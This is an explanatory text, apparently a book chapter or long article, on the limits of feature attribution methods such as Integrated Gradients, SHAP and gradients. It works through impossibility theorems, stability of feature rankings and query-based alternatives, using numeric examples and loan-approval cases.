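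The score of 1 is the exact effect of setting x to 1 instead of 0, but it contains no information about what happens if x rises further. IG computes that information and then loses it by averaging. The gradient of the second function falls steadily from 3 at the baseline to −1 at the input, and the average is 1. A program that printed the gradients along the path would show the change from positive to negative.

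### The theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that every complete and linear attribution method has this problem if the possible networks are complicated enough. They consider rules that use a network's attributions to choose between two possible behaviours near the input, such as rising and falling. Suppose a rule gives "rising" with probability p when the score is 1. It is right about x with probability p and right about 3x − 2x² with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever p is, so a rule that beats a coin flip on one function does worse than one on the other. The theorem shows that, for any number of features, a rule's worst-case chances of being right under the two behaviours add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

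The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The class of possible networks is so rich that a network's behaviour near the input doesn't restrict its behaviour further away. ReLU networks can bend almost anywhere, so they easily meet this condition.
- The baseline lies outside the region around the input that the question is about. If the method averages over many baselines, at least some of them must lie outside it.

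To see how the proof works, fix the two behaviours in a small region, say from 0.9 to 1.1, and then bend the functions between the baseline and that region until they have the same score. The first function can again be x. The second can be

(11/9)x − (20/9) ReLU(x − 0.9)

which climbs from 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9 and then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at the input. Its score is therefore 1 as well. The same trick produces any other score. For a score of 5, for instance, both functions would start at −4.

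With several features, one can add up functions like these, one for each feature. IG and Shapley values satisfy the linearity and dummy axioms, so one can then adjust each feature's score separately. Two networks with opposite behaviour near the input can therefore have the same score for every feature.

The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the scores of attribution methods that are complete and linear, as IG and Shapley values both are. Later papers have misreported it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that it shows completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

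The plain gradient isn't complete, and it does distinguish x from 3x − 2x². Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can succeed at tasks where every complete and linear method fails. However, the gradient only describes the effect of an infinitesimal change. The function x − 0.02 sin(100(x − 1)) stays within 0.02 of x, but its slope at x = 1 is −1. Someone who relied on the gradient would expect raising x to lower the output, but raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases the output from 1 to about 1.11.

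### How often the scores mislead

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average. They proved that, for a simple family of polynomials and baselines that average zero, the attribution has the wrong sign between 28.58 and 50 per cent of the time.

But the rate depends heavily on the family of functions. One such family is ax + bx², with a and b drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the score is a + b and the slope at the input is a + 2b. These have opposite signs only about 10 per cent of the time.

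Trained networks are better evidence than either family. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image data sets. They tested two tasks, on 20 examples each time. The tasks were to choose whether to raise or lower a feature and to find features that do not affect the output. The second task requires a threshold for how small a score must be before the feature counts as having no effect, and they tried 40 thresholds.

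IG and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all cases, so the failure isn't limited to functions constructed to cause it. Gradients sometimes did better on the tabular data.

These results are compatible with IG's good results in the MIB benchmark, where the second prompt supplied both IG's baseline and the replacement activations. IG adds up the effect of moving from the baseline to the input, so it is well suited to predicting the effect of moving back to the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues instead studied small changes around the input.

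### What else the user has to know

The theorem depends on how complicated the network could be. Suppose we know that the slope of a one-feature function changes at a rate of at most K. If the baseline is a distance L below the input, the slope at the input is within KL/2 of the score divided by L.

For 3x − 2x², K is 4. With a baseline of 0, L is 1 and the score is 1, so the slope could be anything from −1 to 3. If K were only 1, the slope would have to lie between 0.5 and 1.5, and we could conclude from the score that the function was rising.

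Moving the baseline closer also helps. With a baseline of 0.9, the score of 3x − 2x² is 1 − 1.08 = −0.08. Dividing by 0.1 gives −0.8, and the slope must lie between −1 and −0.6, so the function is falling. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (2021) proposes a similar change to Shapley values. Its method, Neighbourhood SHAP, draws the values of absent features from inputs near the one being explained. If all of these inputs lie inside the region of interest, the theorem's second assumption no longer holds. But the scores also no longer explain why, for example, an applicant's prediction differs from the average applicant's.

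In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, last revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues study more generally how much a user has to know in advance. The user starts with a set of functions that the model might compute. Seeing the prediction for one input rules out some of them, and seeing the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if, for a large enough random sample of other inputs, it can rule out a pattern of predictions that was still possible before the user saw it. They consider this weak requirement necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

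Common methods fail to clear it when the set of functions is large:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with limited slopes | Functions whose slopes are limited and can't change too quickly |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees with limited depth |

A gradient fails because a function can change direction right next to the explained input, as in the sine example. SHAP uses many other inputs, but a deep tree can treat tiny regions separately, so it can match any finite list of predictions and still have the same SHAP values at the explained input. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations doesn't help.

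This is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' finding that gradients can succeed, because the two results make different assumptions about what the user knows about the function. Günther and colleagues also require explanations to rule functions out with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations could make some functions very unlikely, and their theorems cover only tabular data. They still regard explanations as useful heuristics for exploring data and finding bugs, but they object to high-stakes uses in which people draw firm conclusions about how the model treats other cases.

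Some explanations are informative even for very complicated functions. If a bank tells an applicant what the closest approved application would look like, the applicant learns that every closer application would be refused, so the explanation covers a whole region of possible applications. But practical search methods aren't guaranteed to find the closest one, and without that guarantee the applicant learns the decision for only the one application shown.

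Scores from many inputs can also support a conclusion that one score cannot. Scientists often drop a feature if its absolute SHAP value, averaged over their data, is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this can discard a feature the function depends on. In the paper's example, all the data lie on a ring and the function depends on both coordinates, but the SHAP value of the first coordinate is zero everywhere on the ring. This happens because SHAP also runs the function on points off the ring, and the function's values there bring the score to zero.

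Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the rows include combinations of feature values missing from the original data. They prove that a small average SHAP value over these rows justifies dropping the feature, even if KernelSHAP estimates the Shapley values inaccurately. The guarantee is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem because it uses scores from many inputs to answer a question about the function's whole range.

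Attributions can also serve purposes unrelated to small changes. A lender may want to take the gap between an applicant's score and the average score and divide it among the applicant's features. This requires attributions that add up to the gap, and the theorem is not a reason to avoid them here. But IG and SHAP can mislead in another way when the aim is to find features that are statistically related to the real outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists them, along with gradients and partial dependence plots, among the methods that give importance to variables with no statistical association with the outcome. The weight of a person's clothes in the earlier example is such a variable.

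### Related impossibility results

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves two simpler conflicts between requirements. Without a baseline, completeness would mean that the scores add up to the output itself. If the output is always 7, no feature affects it, so every score should be zero, and the scores can't add up to 7. Completeness also conflicts with the rule that a feature must score zero whenever the output doesn't respond to it near the input. For the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, this rule requires a score of 0, but completeness with a baseline of 0 requires 1.

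Advice on how to change a feature also can't always be both useful and stable. Suppose a model approves applicants whose x is at least 1 or at most −1, and applicants can change x by up to 1. Someone at 0.5 has to raise x, and someone at −0.5 has to lower it. If a positive attribution score means "raise x" and a negative one means "lower x", a score that changes smoothly between these two applicants must be zero at some point. An applicant there would get no direction, although they could change x enough to be approved. If the score jumps from positive to negative instead, two nearly identical applicants get opposite advice.

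Caraker and colleagues study what happens when developers retrain a model. They prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" has a different meaning here, which is that the ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. Suppose income and debt are interchangeable in the training data, and one training run produces a model that relies more on income while another produces one that relies more on debt. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one model and debt first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. The proof of this core result is short, and the researchers checked it with the proof assistant Lean.

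They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public data sets. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 separately trained models reduced flips in the order of two features to less than 1 per cent of the time, but interchangeable features were reported as ties. This instability matters when someone treats one network's ranking as a fact about lending in general, or expects it to hold after the next update. It doesn't affect measurements on one fixed network.

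### What the average causal effect hides

The average causal effect (ACE) isn't complete, so Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover it. But you still can't tell from a single ACE value whether a function is rising or falling. Over the range from 0 to 1, the function x averages 0.5 and 9x − 6x² averages 2.5. At x = 1 their values are 1 and 3, so both have an ACE of 0.5, but x is rising there and 9x − 6x² is falling.

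The full ACE curve solves this problem for a single feature, because it is the function itself, shifted up or down. With two features, opposite effects can cancel out, as in the earlier product example, so even the whole curve can be the same for two different networks. Suppose x₂ is 1 for half the population and −1 for the other half, and compare these functions:

f = x₁

g = x₁ − 2x₁x₂

The ACE curve of x₁ is the same for f and g. But when x₂ = 1, g equals −x₁, so raising x₁ raises f and lowers g.

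Averaging can also hide sudden changes. If a network approves a loan whenever income plus savings exceeds a limit, each applicant's result jumps from refusal to approval at a particular income. Because applicants have different savings, the average curve rises gradually. To find their own threshold, applicants would have to keep savings at the actual value and vary income.

### Asking the network directly

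Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach in general, which is to define the task precisely and then run the network on altered inputs until there are enough results to answer it. They prove that this can succeed where complete and linear attributions fail, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. In their example, ten features require about 20,000 runs, while a single feature requires 5 by the same formula. Changing one feature while the others stay fixed is a single-feature problem, so testing ten features separately would take about 50 runs. Letting all the pixels of an image change together would take too many runs to be practical.

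In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) apply direct querying to loan refusals. Their score for a feature is the proportion of permitted changes to it that would lead to approval. In one of their examples, an applicant has three existing loans and no guarantor. Reducing the loans to two or none would lead to approval, but reducing them to one would not, so the score for loans is 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so its score is 1. Age scores 0 because nobody can choose to change it.

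They compared this with explanations that listed the four features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. For a logistic regression model trained on credit data from the company FICO, 77.3 per cent of the SHAP explanations and 92.7 per cent of the LIME explanations included no feature that could lead to approval if changed alone. These figures are high partly because only 41 per cent of the refused applicants had such a feature, so even a perfect method would have found none for the other 59 per cent. Among the applicants who had one, SHAP listed at least one for about 55 per cent and LIME for about 18 per cent.

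SHAP and LIME often listed features that applicants couldn't change, or couldn't change enough. Leaving out the unchangeable features helped only a little, and 70.3 per cent of the SHAP explanations still listed nothing useful. The theorem doesn't explain these failures, because raising a feature's value in a logistic regression always moves the prediction in the same direction.

In more complicated models, even moving a feature in the right direction may not be enough to change the prediction. Cheon and colleagues describe an applicant who was using 99 per cent of their available credit. The model would approve the loan if this fell below 50.4 per cent or to between 65.1 and 67.7 per cent, but not if it fell to 55 per cent. No single score for credit use could convey this. The researchers looked for such cases by trying 500 random changes to each feature. If none of the 500 leads to approval,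 one can be 99 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the permitted changes would. The range from 65.1 to 67.7 covers 2.6 per cent of the scale from 0 to 100, so about 13 of 500 evenly spread changes would fall within it.
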